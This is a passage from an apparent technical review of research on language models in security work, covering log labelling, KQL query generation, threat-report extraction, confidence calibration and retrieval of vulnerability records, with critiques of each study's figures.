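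The "Invalid user admin" line comes from this study, which shows the free version's answer beside the analyst's. Only 2 of the 17 codes match. Five of the mismatches are between "Other" and "Unknown", a matter of convention that a model can't predict. An example meant only to show the format can also supply wrong answers. Six of the model's codes are the same as in the prompt's sample answer, which was unrelated to this log. Copying the whole sample would still have matched the analyst on six fields instead of two.

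The best setup scored 0.579, matching the analyst on 512 of 884 field values. Four fields, including brand abuse and social engineering, were nearly always right because they rarely applied. On the other 13, the model's answers matched the analyst's 46% of the time. Its severity rating differed from the analyst's in 50 of the 52 logs, usually because it answered "Other" where the analyst chose a level.

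This seems to be due to missing knowledge. The official guideline lists the values but doesn't explain how to choose between them, so the researchers wrote their own rules but left them out of the prompt. Under one rule, TT:AC-CR means login attempts with different users, although a single log line can show only one user. The obvious next experiment is to give the model these rules along with the official guideline. It would also need a second analyst, because the current score measures agreement with only one.

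### Table names and sample values for database queries

Analysts also need to search logs, which they do in a query language such as KQL, used in Microsoft's security products. To write a correct KQL query, a model needs the schema (the names of the tables and their columns) and the exact spelling of the values in the database. If a successful connection is recorded as `ConnectionSuccess`, a query for `Success` would return nothing, and an analyst could easily take the empty result to mean that no attack happened.

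Microsoft's *NL2KQL* (2024) retrieves the relevant parts of the schema and similar solved examples, then repairs errors in the finished query. In *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025), Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues rebuilt the system and tested it with nine models on 230 requests. The prompt contained the nine most relevant tables, sample values and two examples. This raised the share of GPT-4o's queries that used only real columns from 27% to 88%. For five small models, the share rose from almost zero to between 28% and 71%. The cost of GPT-4o's 230 queries rose from $0.14 to $3.00.

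A valid query can still search for the wrong thing. Muzammil and colleagues illustrate their task with a request for devices that connected to 89.12.55.1, but the accompanying query filters on `LocalIP`, the device's own address, so it would find devices that had used that address themselves. With the added material, GPT-5 wrote more valid queries (86%, up from 70%), but its score for choosing the right tables fell from 0.70 to 0.28. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, which penalises anything beyond a terse reference answer. The examples came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Gemini had an advantage when the researchers tested it.

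Sample values don't seem to have helped. The score for filtering on the right values barely changed for GPT-4o (0.54 to 0.55) or Gemini (0.54 to 0.53), but GPT-5's fell from 0.52 to 0.38. The researchers left the values out of their final design to shorten the prompt and give the small model fewer chances to invent names, but they didn't test the values separately.

They tested the schema's effect separately in that final design, where a small model drafts the query and Gemini 2.0 Flash corrects it. When Gemini had the schema, 91% of the final queries were valid, compared with 54% when it didn't. In another test, they added rules to the small model's prompt telling it to follow the schema it already had. Validity fell from 75% to 60%, which suggests that reminding a model to use the right columns can't replace checking that it used them.

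*text2ql* (2026) reports a cleaner ablation, though on general database questions rather than security logs. Accuracy was 43.6% with no schema, 52.4% with table names, and 62.0% when alternative names for columns and values were added. These alternative names link the user's wording to the database's, which a list of sample values alone may not do.

### Memory of earlier events

Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files or tasks. For example, GPT-5 mini treated the name of a harmless script, `login_keys_64bit.bat`, as a sign of password theft. An analyst who had worked on that network for a month might have recognised the script, so adding a record of earlier events to the prompt seems promising.

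Guo and Farooque (2025), in *Memory-Augmented Log Analysis with Phi-4-mini*, built such a record for a small Microsoft model. It works like this:

1. The model reads a network record and writes a short summary with a verdict.
2. The summary goes into a short-term memory of the ten most recent, each with a score for how likely an attack is.
3. When this memory is full, the model merges the ten summaries into one. If their combined score is above 0.9, the merged summary also goes into a long-term memory.
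4. For each new record, a search finds the ten most similar summaries in long-term memory. The prompt then contains the record, the short-term summaries, the retrieved summaries and the instructions.

On the public dataset UNSW-NB15, the system caught 98.7% of attacks, the highest recall of the four methods compared, but its precision was only 53.7% and its accuracy 53.6%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 98.7% of the normal records, so it couldn't tell attacks from normal traffic. About 55% of the test records were attacks, so a program that always answered "attack" would have had slightly higher accuracy and F1. A version that retrieved ATT&CK descriptions instead of memories caught only 41.6% of attacks, but it flagged about 24% of normal records, so it could distinguish the two to some extent.

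Guo and Farooque did no ablation that removed either memory, so the cause is uncertain. One likely cause is the rule for long-term memory, which admits only summaries with a high attack score. The model therefore sees each new record alongside suspected attacks and few if any normal cases. Nobody checked these entries, although Guo and Farooque describe them as verified. To show the model what is normal, the memory would also need to store harmless events, preferably with an analyst's verdict.

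### Linking events together

Earlier events may also be more useful if the prompt shows how they are connected. Suppose a web server's log records a request containing `cat /etc/passwd`, a command that prints the list of user accounts. The request alone is evidence only of an attempted attack. If the operating system's log also records the command running and the network log records account names leaving the server, the attack succeeded.

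Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SecLog-Bench*, tested whether models can make this kind of judgement. Given a set of related events, the model had to decide whether they showed preparation, execution, a result, or too little to tell. In one experiment, GPT-5.4 received the same 96 cases in three forms:

| Form of the evidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original logs from all three sources | 27.1% |
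| Shortened logs in a flat list | 29.2% |
| The same shortened logs, with related events linked | 50.0% |

Linking the events raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while shortening the logs barely improved it. Linking them also reduced the share of answers with a serious reasoning error, such as contradicting the evidence, from 39.6% to 16.7%. The flat and linked versions contained the same evidence, so the model had been failing to connect facts already in the prompt.

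The 50% figure probably overstates GPT-5.4's accuracy. On the full set of 216 cases, it got 72 (33.3%) right with linked evidence. If it answered the 96 cases the same way both times, it got only 24 of the other 120 right, fewer than guessing would give. The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 44.4% right, and fewer than half of its correct answers came with reasoning that met the researchers' standard.

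Organising the logs doesn't help every model. Anand and colleagues converted raw logs into lines that each link a process to the file, process or connection it acted on. Llama 4 Maverick did better with these lines on all four tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the raw logs on three and equally well with both on the fourth.

Linking events is also harder outside a laboratory. Wang and colleagues staged the attacks themselves and recorded extra markers, such as where each web request began and ended. Few working networks have these markers, so a security team would have to install similar recording tools or infer the links from times and addresses. A wrong link could make two unrelated events look like a successful attack.

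## Reading a threat report placed in the prompt

A threat report pasted into the prompt usually contains all the facts the model needs to identify the attacker, the date, the malware and the vulnerability. The model only has to pick the right names and dates from the many in the text. From CISA's MOVEit advisory, it should extract CL0P, late May 2023, LEMURLOOT and CVE-2023-34362, without mixing in details of the gang's earlier campaigns.

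Security teams want to automate the extraction of indicators from threat reports because doing it by hand is slow. In a test by the security company SentinelOne, described in *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, analysts took 41 minutes on average to extract the indicators from a report and record their context, while language models took about 3.3 minutes. Pattern matching is even faster at finding anything with a fixed format, such as a file hash or a CVE number, but it can't tell an attacker's domain from a harmless one that the report mentions in passing. A language model is therefore mainly useful for selecting which matches are relevant to the attack.

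### The 2025 study

Early tests of extraction reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, point out that these tests used inputs of 18 to 106 words. They instead used 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words, the longest of which was 21,569 words. The reports cover campaigns by 86 hacking groups between 2008 and 2020.

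The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. They had to identify the group, the campaign's start date and the CVEs the group exploited, and choose the attack vector (the way in, such as an email attachment) from a fixed list. They didn't have to name malware. The table gives precision and recall for prompts without examples. The two are the same where a report has only one right answer.

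| Item | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CVEs: precision / recall | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.90 |
| Attack vectors: precision / recall | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.67 / 0.83 |

The models missed few of the exploited vulnerabilities but wrongly listed many others. Gemini listed about four wrong ones for every nine it got right. Mezzi and colleagues blame these errors on the background material in real reports, which often describe other groups that used the same methods or other campaigns by the same group. In one of their examples, a model extracts everything correctly from a single paragraph but returns more than one group and start date when given the whole report.

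This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of length. The earlier tests also used different models, datasets and tasks, and Mezzi and colleagues didn't systematically compare short and long versions of the same reports.

Solved examples in the prompt raised F1 for CVEs by 0.03 to 0.06 but lowered it for groups by 0.03 to 0.07. The researchers held back 30% of the reports for this test, or about 105, so a drop of 0.07 amounts to about seven reports and could be chance. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's F1 for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered its F1 for groups from 0.89 to 0.80. GPT-4o and Mistral mostly got worse with fine-tuning. However, their fine-tuned scores are identical in all twelve cells of the results table, which is unlikely for two different models, so one set may be a copying error.

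Mezzi and colleagues also asked the models about each group without a report, giving only its name and a short description. F1 for the CVEs the group had exploited was between 0.08 and 0.19, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 with a report. The questions differ, since one covers a group's whole history and the other a single campaign. Still, the gap is so large that the reports clearly supplied facts the models didn't know, which supports prompt augmentation much more than the paper's title suggests.

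The format of a report can also affect the result. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gave models threat reports as page images and asked multiple-choice questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose every correct option and no others. The models got 43% to 53% of the questions right, and scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher when they received the extracted text instead. SentinelOne found that tables with several hashes in one row caused some models to miss indicators, especially where the columns lacked clear labels.

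### Repeating the same question

To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran each extraction ten times with the same random seed and a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick the most probable next token. The scores still varied, but the widest interval they report for extraction is 0.02. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) ran MiniMax-M3 five times on a related task and found similarly small differences, with a standard deviation in F1 of about 0.01.

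Single runs may vary more than Mezzi and colleagues' intervals imply, because the intervals describe the average of ten runs. GPT-4o with examples scored 0.72 on campaigns in the main results, but its interval over the ten repeats is 0.69 to 0.70. A model can also get the same F1 on two runs while making different mistakes. If it misses a CVE in one report on the first run and a CVE in another report on the second, the vulnerability a team leaves unpatched will depend on which run it used.

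SentinelOne looked at individual answers from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that the models switched between defensible answers from run to run when a report was ambiguous. For example, an IP address might appear without explanation in a table of indicators, in a report mostly about the attackers' command servers. One analyst might label it a command server, while a stricter one would say the report doesn't give its purpose. SentinelOne's answer key accepts either answer in such cases. The prompt also lets the model answer "None" when the evidence is too weak, so it doesn't have to guess.

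### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

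Mezzi and colleagues could do this only for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models for which they could see token probabilities. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each answer to get its confidence. With no examples in the prompt, the error was 0.28 for CVEs, 0.25 for campaigns, 0.16 for groups and 0.13 for attack vectors. Adding examples raised the error for CVEs to 0.35. Fine-tuning cut it to 0.18 but nearly doubled the error for campaigns, to 0.48.

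They conclude that the models are overconfident, but this measure doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Multiplying token probabilities also penalises long answers. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 95%, the product is about 60%, so a correct list of several CVEs can score low just because it is long.

### Where the wrong answers come from

In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested two cheap new models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on the same collection of reports in October 2026. On the 93 test reports, the models found between 81% and 98% of the groups, CVEs and attack vectors in the answer key, but their precision was only 0.06 to 0.34. GLM listed an average of 15.1 CVEs per report, although the key never has more than two. The larger GPT-6.1-Sol did no better on CVEs, with a precision of 0.057. A simple search for CVE numbers might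 do about as well.

The apparent drop in CVE precision since 2025, from around 0.7 to 0.06, doesn't show whether the newer models read reports better or worse. Qian counts every extracted mention as an answer, while the earlier study counted only the main entities, and Qian warns against comparing the two sets of figures.

Qian's main contribution is identifying what the extra answers are. Two other language models labelled a sample of 360 answers, judging whether each appeared in the report, whether it belonged to the incident in question, and whether the model had described its role correctly. Qian then weighted the results to represent the full set of answers. Qian calls the resulting percentages shares of the false positives, but they add up to 100 only when the correct answers are included. The right-hand column below corrects this by excluding answers that matched the key.

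| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Share of answers not in the key |
|---|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 65.6% | 75% |
| Part of the incident, but missing from the key | 19.9% | 23% |
| Correct | 10.0% | – |
| In the key, but judged not to be part of the incident | 2.7% | – |
| Not in the report | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Unresolved, or given the wrong role | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The models almost never invented a name. About three-quarters of the apparent errors were real names from outside the campaign in question, such as a vulnerability the same group had used years earlier. Nearly a quarter were arguably correct, because the answer key lists only the main entities of each campaign.

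The instructions also caused some of the background answers. When Qian asked for main entities only, average F1 for groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 for GLM. The same instruction barely helped with CVEs. Limiting DeepSeek to three answers raised its precision on CVEs from 0.06 to 0.38, but its average F1 hardly changed, so it was giving shorter lists without getting much better at choosing what to include.

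Matching rules create other apparent errors. A strict grader whose key has CL0P would reject the gang's other name, TA505. Qian's appendix reports that accepting aliases raised DeepSeek's precision on groups from 0.39 to 0.57. The effect is even larger in relationship extraction, where the key might have "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon" and the model might answer "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". Hakim and Song scored one fixed set of GPT-4o's answers under seven rules, and F1 ranged from 0.16 with exact matching to 0.70 with the most lenient rule. They could reconstruct the matching rule for only five of the twelve published systems and benchmarks they examined. No automatic rule they tested agreed with human reviewers on more than 71% of cases, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 86%.

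Qian explains much of what went wrong in 2025 but doesn't change the earlier conclusion. An analyst who receives fifteen CVEs and needs two still has to read the report, even if all fifteen are in it. Qian also didn't score start dates, which may have been the hardest part of the campaign answers in the earlier study. The breakdown of errors depends on labels from two language models, which no human expert had checked. The models agreed fairly well, but both could have made the same mistakes.

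### Choosing what a person should check

If a model's confidence can separate good answers from bad ones, an analyst can check the most promising first. Qian compared three signals: the model's stated confidence, how often an answer came up in five extra runs, and how often the name appeared in the report. The table shows how much higher precision was in the top 30% of answers than overall, in percentage points, first for DeepSeek and then for GLM.

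| Signal | Groups | CVEs | Attack vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 4.2 / 31.9 | 6.3 / 10.9 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Repetition across runs | 17.9 / 22.5 | 11.8 / 13.1 | 15.3 / 15.7 |
| Mentions in the report | 36.7 / 34.0 | 8.4 / 8.2 | −3.4 / −6.3 |

Counting mentions works best for groups, probably because a report keeps naming the group it is about. It fails for attack vectors because reports often use other terms, such as "malicious hyperlink", instead of the standard name. Repetition helps with all three, though Qian calls it free without counting the five extra runs.

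The models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. More than 97% of their confidence ratings were between 80 and 100, even for CVEs, where about 6% of the answers were right. The calibration error for CVEs was 0.84 to 0.94 with stated confidence and 0.16 to 0.21 with confidence estimated from repetition.

For CVEs, checking the 20% of answers that recurred most often would catch 96% of the correct ones. The same approach can backfire with groups, where 11 of the 13 highest-ranked answers were wrong. The rankings still helped on 30 newer reports, but Qian had to reset the cut-off scores. A team would therefore need to test the method on its own reports before deciding which answers to skip.

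A model can misread a threat report and still state very high confidence in its answer. Qian added one sentence to each of 45 reports, naming a fake vulnerability and explicitly marking it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still tied the fake vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of the reports, and GLM did so in 4.5%. Average stated confidence in these wrong answers was about 98 out of 100. When Qian instead wrote that the attackers had used the vulnerability, both models nearly always accepted it. This is less serious, because a careful human with no other source would probably accept it too. Teams need a separate way to handle contradictory or planted reports.

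### Triage, search and drafting at Microsoft

Analysts also have to decide which reports are worth reading, look for more sources and write up what they find. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all three stages using work from Microsoft's threat intelligence team. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all much older than the best models of late 2026.

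In triage, the models chose which of 488 articles deserved further work. The published rates imply that the analysts had accepted 99 of them. Given a short description of each incident, GPT-4o accepted 273 articles, including 98 of the 99, which would have left analysts with 44% fewer articles to review. Given the full articles, it accepted 326, 53 more, and caught the one it had missed. All four models had lower precision with the full article, and GPT-4o used more than three times as many tokens. A good summary may therefore be better than the full article for deciding what to read.

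In the search stage, each model started from an article and searched for web pages with more information about the same incident. GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 useful pages and o3-mini found 3.0, but the fine-tuned models found fewer than 0.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models search less because they already have more information about the incidents. Searching less would be a problem when the incident is new. The standard for a useful page was also lenient, because a language model judged only whether each page contained something new, not whether it was true.

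For drafting, Chen and colleagues compared the plain models with their Threat Research Agent, which retrieves material from the web and internal databases, checks technical details against sources such as VirusTotal, and adds expert feedback to its prompts. The agent raised precision on indicators of compromise by 2 to 5 percentage points; for GPT-4o, it rose from 82% to 85%. (The paper's text gives a gain of 26 points, but its table doesn't support this.) GPT-4o took almost four times as long with the agent. Precision on attack techniques also rose, by 1 to 7 points, but recall fell slightly for every model.

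The agent improved GPT-4o's descriptions of the attackers much more than its explanations of the attack's cause. On a five-point scale, with GPT-4o itself as the judge, accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.7 for the descriptions and from 3.5 to 3.8 for the explanations. An article about an incident usually explains how the attack worked, while the group's history and usual victims are often in other sources. Added knowledge probably helped most where the original article lacked the answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test the outside sources and the expert feedback separately, so either could account for the gain.

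One of their examples shows the benefit of wider reading. The agent's report on a botnet of MikroTik routers noted that many of the devices came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password. The expert who reviewed it had read several articles on the incident without noticing this.

The value of checking against a database depends on what the database contains. Chen and colleagues caught a plain model presenting the ID of a software change as a file hash, a mistake that a look-up could expose. But in the agent's report on an attack on Ivanti's remote-access products, VirusTotal confirmed only one of the four hashes listed and had no record of the other three. Those three could be mistakes, or they could be too new for anyone to have submitted, so a filter that removed every unconfirmed hash could discard the indicators of a new attack.

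## Finding the right vulnerability record

A question about a vulnerability usually comes with no documents attached, so a program has to find the right record, whereas an analyst who pastes a threat report into a prompt has already chosen what the model will read. Ampel and Samtani (2026), in *HackerSignal*, collected 340,536 descriptions from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), many of them for closely related flaws. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, calls retrieval the field's most active area.

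### From a question to a ranking

The program first splits the collection into passages, and a careless split can separate a vulnerability's number from its description. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, cut CVE records into passages of up to 512 characters. If a longer record has its number only at the top, the second passage describes a flaw without identifying it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, try to keep all the text about one CVE together and label it with its number. Alhuzali (2025), in *LLM-powered threat intelligence*, splits ATT&CK pages twice, first into passages of 2,000 characters for context and then into pieces of 500 characters for precision. Many CVE descriptions need no splitting, since those in Ampel and Samtani's collection average 47 words.

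Embedding search then treats the lists of numbers for the question and a passage, a and b, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Embedding search can match "hijacking a login" to a passage about "account takeover", although the phrases share no important words, but it can also rank irrelevant records first. *From Embedding Geometry to Spectral Search* (2026) reports a search of CVE records for cross-site request forgery, an attack that makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. The top result was a memory bug in the Linux kernel, with a similarity of 0.783. The fifth result scored 0.775, so the scores barely separated the candidates, and none of the top 25 was a clear match.

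Keyword search needs the question and the passage to contain the same words. The standard method, BM25, adds up a score for each word q in the question Q that also appears in the passage D:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

IDF(q) = ln[(N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) + 1]

IDF measures how rare a word is, where N is the number of passages and n(q) is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 340,536 passages, a CVE number that appears in only one has an IDF of about 12.3. A word that appears in 100,000 passages has an IDF of about 1.2, so a match on the CVE number counts about ten times as much.

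The rest of the formula accounts for repetition and length. f(q, D) is how often the word appears in the passage, and k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits the benefit of repeating it. With k₁ at 1.2 and a passage of average length, one appearance multiplies the IDF by 1, two multiply it by 1.375, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2. |D| is the passage's length, and avgdl is the average passage length. The setting b, usually 0.75, lowers the scores of long passages because they contain more words of every kind.

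Hybrid search combines the two methods. Borah and colleagues use a weighted sum:

score = α × keyword score + (1 − α) × embedding score

BM25 scores have no upper limit, so the program first rescales them to give the best candidate 1 and the worst 0. However, the best candidate gets 1 even if it is a poor match. Zhou and colleagues gave keywords a weight of 0.75 because their questions contained CVE numbers. Borah and colleagues don't report their α.

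### A bonus for the exact number

Borah and colleagues also look for anything in the question with the format of a CVE number, and add 1.0 to the score of each passage that contains the same number. To see why this might help, take the question "Which MOVEit Transfer version fixes CVE-2023-36934?" Their keyword search splits the question at the spaces, so the last item it looks for is the number with a question mark attached, which matches nothing. The search has to rely on the other words, and the record of the earlier MOVEit flaw contains those too. With invented scores and α set to 0.5, the ranking could look like this:

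| Record | Keyword | Embedding | Weighted sum | Bonus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-34362 (the earlier MOVEit flaw) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| CVE-2023-36934 (the right record) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| A flaw in another file-transfer program | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

Without the bonus, the wrong record ranks first, and a model that followed it would probably answer 2023.0.1 instead of 2023.0.4. In practice, the bonus of 1.0 works more like a filter than a small adjustment, because the weighted sum can't exceed 1 and so a matching record always scores at least as high as one that doesn't match.

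The match has to cover the whole number, because a program that looks for "CVE-2024-5022" anywhere in the text will also find it inside CVE-2024-50221. Matching the number against each record's label is also safer than matching it against the record's text, because some descriptions mention other CVEs to say they are different flaws.

### The gain from each step

Borah and colleagues tested these steps with the small model Llama 3 8B on 466 statements about vulnerabilities, mostly from 2024. The model had to answer true, false or "don't know". The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages, which are averages over ten runs.

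| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 276 |
| Plain RAG (embedding search only) | 57.6% | 268 |
| Hybrid search | 62.5% | 291 |
| Hybrid search with CVE matching | 72.7% | 339 |
| Context prepared by hand | 82.8% | 386 |

With nothing added to the prompt, the model answered "false" every time, so its 59.2% accuracy is the share of false statements and shows no knowledge of the vulnerabilities. A useful system has to beat that figure by a clear margin. Plain RAG scored below it, and hybrid search scored only 3 points above it, which could be chance with 466 questions. CVE matching added another 10 points, much more than the other changes to the search.

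In the last row, the model had carefully prepared context and still got about 80 statements wrong. These were errors in reading the context, so better search alone could not have fixed them. With the best automatic search, the model got about 127 wrong. The difference of about 47 comes from finding the wrong passages or presenting the right ones badly.

The results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. The scores in the table are for a temperature of 0.7. Hybrid search with CVE matching scored 76.3% at 0.01 and 67.2% at 1.0. Without the matching, hybrid search fell to 57.1% at 1.0, below the score for always answering "false". Lowering the temperature only requires changing a setting, and here it raised the score about as much as switching from no retrieval to hybrid search.

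Retrieval mattered less for questions about CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. On 103 multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 scored 85.4% (88 correct) with nothing added, 86.4% (89) with plain RAG and 92.2% (95) with hybrid search. The 85.4% score suggests that the model had learned much of the catalogue in training, which is plausible because CWE has far fewer entries than CVE and changes more slowly. This test didn't use exact matching because most of the questions didn't contain an identifier. The seven more correct answers with hybrid search than with nothing added are encouraging but could partly be luck.

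The choice of embedding model made little difference. Borah and colleagues tried five on the CWE questions, and each got between 91 and 95 right. The best had 335 million parameters, but one with 23 million answered only two fewer correctly. A team with limited hardware would probably lose little accuracy by using the smaller one.

### Firefox or Focus

One error that Borah and colleagues print shows how near-identical text can mislead, though perhaps not in the way they intended. The model had to judge the statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS before version 126. The first passage in its prompt described a flaw in Focus for iOS before version 126, and the model answered "false".

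The paper counts this as a mistake and says the passage explicitly confirms the statement. But its quotation replaces the key words, "Focus for", with an ellipsis. MITRE's *CVE-2024-5022* (2024), the official record, lists only Focus for iOS as affected, and Focus is a separate browser made by the same company as Firefox. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5022* (2024) gives the product's machine-readable name as `firefox_focus`, so someone who read only that name could take Focus for a version of Firefox. By the wording of the official record, though, "false" is the better answer.

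The answer "false" may not show that the model read the passage correctly, since it also answered "false" to every question when it had no context. Borah and colleagues suggest that the word "Focus" or the messy formatting may have misled the model. The passage had lost spaces and sentence breaks, and the other two passages in the prompt were about unrelated products. If other questions in the set have the same problem, the 82.8% for hand-prepared context understates how well the model read.

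Even if exact matching finds the record for CVE-2024-5022, the model must still distinguish Focus from Firefox, whose product names differ by one word. A company that confuses the two might update Firefox on its phones and leave Focus vulnerable. Software inventories and vulnerability records often both use machine-readable names, so a program could compare these names directly and give the model the result.

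### Following the number to other documents

Zhou and colleagues also found that plain RAG failed on CVE records when they tested it on high-severity vulnerabilities whose records had changed. Context recall, the share of claims in the reference answer that the retrieved text supports, was 0.01 with plain RAG and 0.46 with a system that split the text differently, gave more weight to keywords and reworded the questions. GPT-4o mini scored 0.32 for answer correctness with no retrieval, 0.28 with plain RAG and 0.83 with the modified system. A recall of 0.01 is so low that the plain system may have been badly set up, and the test doesn't show which of the changes helped.

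On average, the text that plain RAG retrieved supported 70% of the claims in its answers, even though that text contained almost nothing that answered the question. Checking whether an answer agrees with its sources therefore won't show that the sources are about the wrong vulnerability.

Search can work much better when the query and the record share wording. Ampel and Samtani took 1,990 texts, such as exploit code, advisories and notes on software fixes, and searched for the NVD description of the flaw each one concerned. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 when the right record comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. The best embedding and hybrid searches reached 0.71, but in a sample of 240 texts they checked by hand, 112 shared a passage word for word with the NVD description. In a pilot with posts from hacker forums, which are much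 less formal, the score was only 0.08.

About a fifth of the texts in the sample could reasonably match more than one CVE, but a search got no credit for ranking the second-best match first. A security team may find two or three plausible records more useful than one.

The document that best matches a question can describe the right vulnerability but be out of date. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in lodash, a popular code library, is still unpatched. The original disclosure closely matches the question and states that there is no fix. A release note from two months later announces the fix, but it describes a new version rather than a vulnerability, and it ranked 420th by embedding similarity in a collection of 2,300 documents.

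Bacellar addresses this by searching in two stages. The first finds a relevant document by similarity, and the second looks up everything else about the same package or CVE, however it is worded. On real security advisories, the top five results included the document that settled the matter for 97.5% of questions, up from 27.0%. GPT-4o mini then wrongly said that a patched flaw was "not patched" for 16% of questions, down from 39%. The model can still get the answer wrong when the search results include the patch notice.

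Reranking is another way to improve a search. A slower model reads the query with each leading candidate, then reorders the candidates. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) used reranking to match 119 programming tasks to the CWE weaknesses they risked introducing. Embedding search alone put the right weakness in the top five for 47.1% of tasks, and adding reranking raised this to 67.2%. Rewriting the queries and the catalogue improved the results further.

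### Models that choose their own lookups

In all these systems, a program decides what to search for, usually before the model sees anything. Another approach is to give the model the search tools and let it decide. This should help with questions that take several steps, where no single passage may contain the whole answer. For example, to find the attack patterns that exploit the weakness behind CVE-2023-34362, a system has to go from the CVE to CWE-89 and from there to CAPEC-66.

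Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2026), in *MITRE-SAGE*, built such a system in August 2026 from small open models. Its knowledge comes from the NVD and MITRE's catalogues, with web search as a supplement. It works like this:

1. An orchestrator, Qwen2.5-14B, reads the question, decides which sources it needs and writes a separate request for each.
2. A graph agent turns its request into a database query. The database stores each vulnerability, weakness, technique and so on as a point, with links between related points, so the query can follow the links from a CVE to its attack patterns.
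3. A text agent searches the written records. It uses BM25 alone when the request contains an identifier, and hybrid search when it contains a description.
4. A web agent sends three queries to the search engine DuckDuckGo and collects the top three results for each.
5. A summarising agent for each source removes irrelevant material. The orchestrator then consults another source or writes the answer. It can call each agent only once.

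The text agent's hybrid search combines two rankings using only each record's position in them, so the rankings' scores can be on different scales. A record's combined score is the sum of 1/(k + position) from each ranking, where k is a constant.

Habibzadeh and colleagues wrote a 3,000-question test covering eight tasks and used it to compare MITRE-SAGE with several models that had no retrieval and with an ordinary hybrid RAG system built on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives accuracy on the four multiple-choice tasks.

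| Task | GPT-4.1, no retrieval | Hybrid RAG | MITRE-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow links between records | 31.0% | 22.8% | 89.0% |
| Identify a record from its links and a description | 38.4% | 32.4% | 72.4% |
| Identify a record from a description alone | 62.0% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Match a detection rule to an ATT&CK technique | 86.0% | 54.0% | 65.2% |

MITRE-SAGE also did best on three of the four tasks with written answers, and so on five of the eight tasks overall. Its largest gain over GPT-4.1 was 58 points, for following links. On questions about attack groups and malware, its correctness score was 0.51, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4.1. A quarter of that score measures similarity to the reference answer. Without that part, the factual accuracy scores come to about 0.42 and 0.03.

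These gains are large, but the comparison favours MITRE-SAGE. Habibzadeh and colleagues generated six of the tasks from the same catalogues that MITRE-SAGE searches, and the system lost on both tasks that came from other sources. GPT-4.1 had no access to the catalogues, so its low scores show mainly that it hadn't memorised them. They also didn't test the system with each agent removed in turn, although the results suggest that the graph accounted for most of the gain on tasks involving links.

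The simpler hybrid RAG system beat MITRE-SAGE by almost 10 points at finding a record from a description, the task closest to the search problem in the rest of this field. It did poorly when the question named a record and asked about its contents, scoring 0.33 for correctness against MITRE-SAGE's 0.53. Most of those questions were about CVEs, and MITRE-SAGE uses only keyword search for identifiers. Its higher score fits Borah and colleagues' finding that the exact number is the best clue, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

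### Search tools and database tools

A stronger model doesn't necessarily use tools well. In *CortexCTI*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a collection of CVE, CWE, CAPEC and ATT&CK records and 321 summaries of threat reports. The model could take up to 20 steps on each question. They varied its tools on a sample of 150 questions. The table gives F1 for the questions that required getting from one catalogue entry to another.

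| How the model gets the records | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shell commands on the raw files | 0.511 |
| The same, with two search tools | 0.538 |
| The same, with tools to open a record and follow its links | 0.744 |
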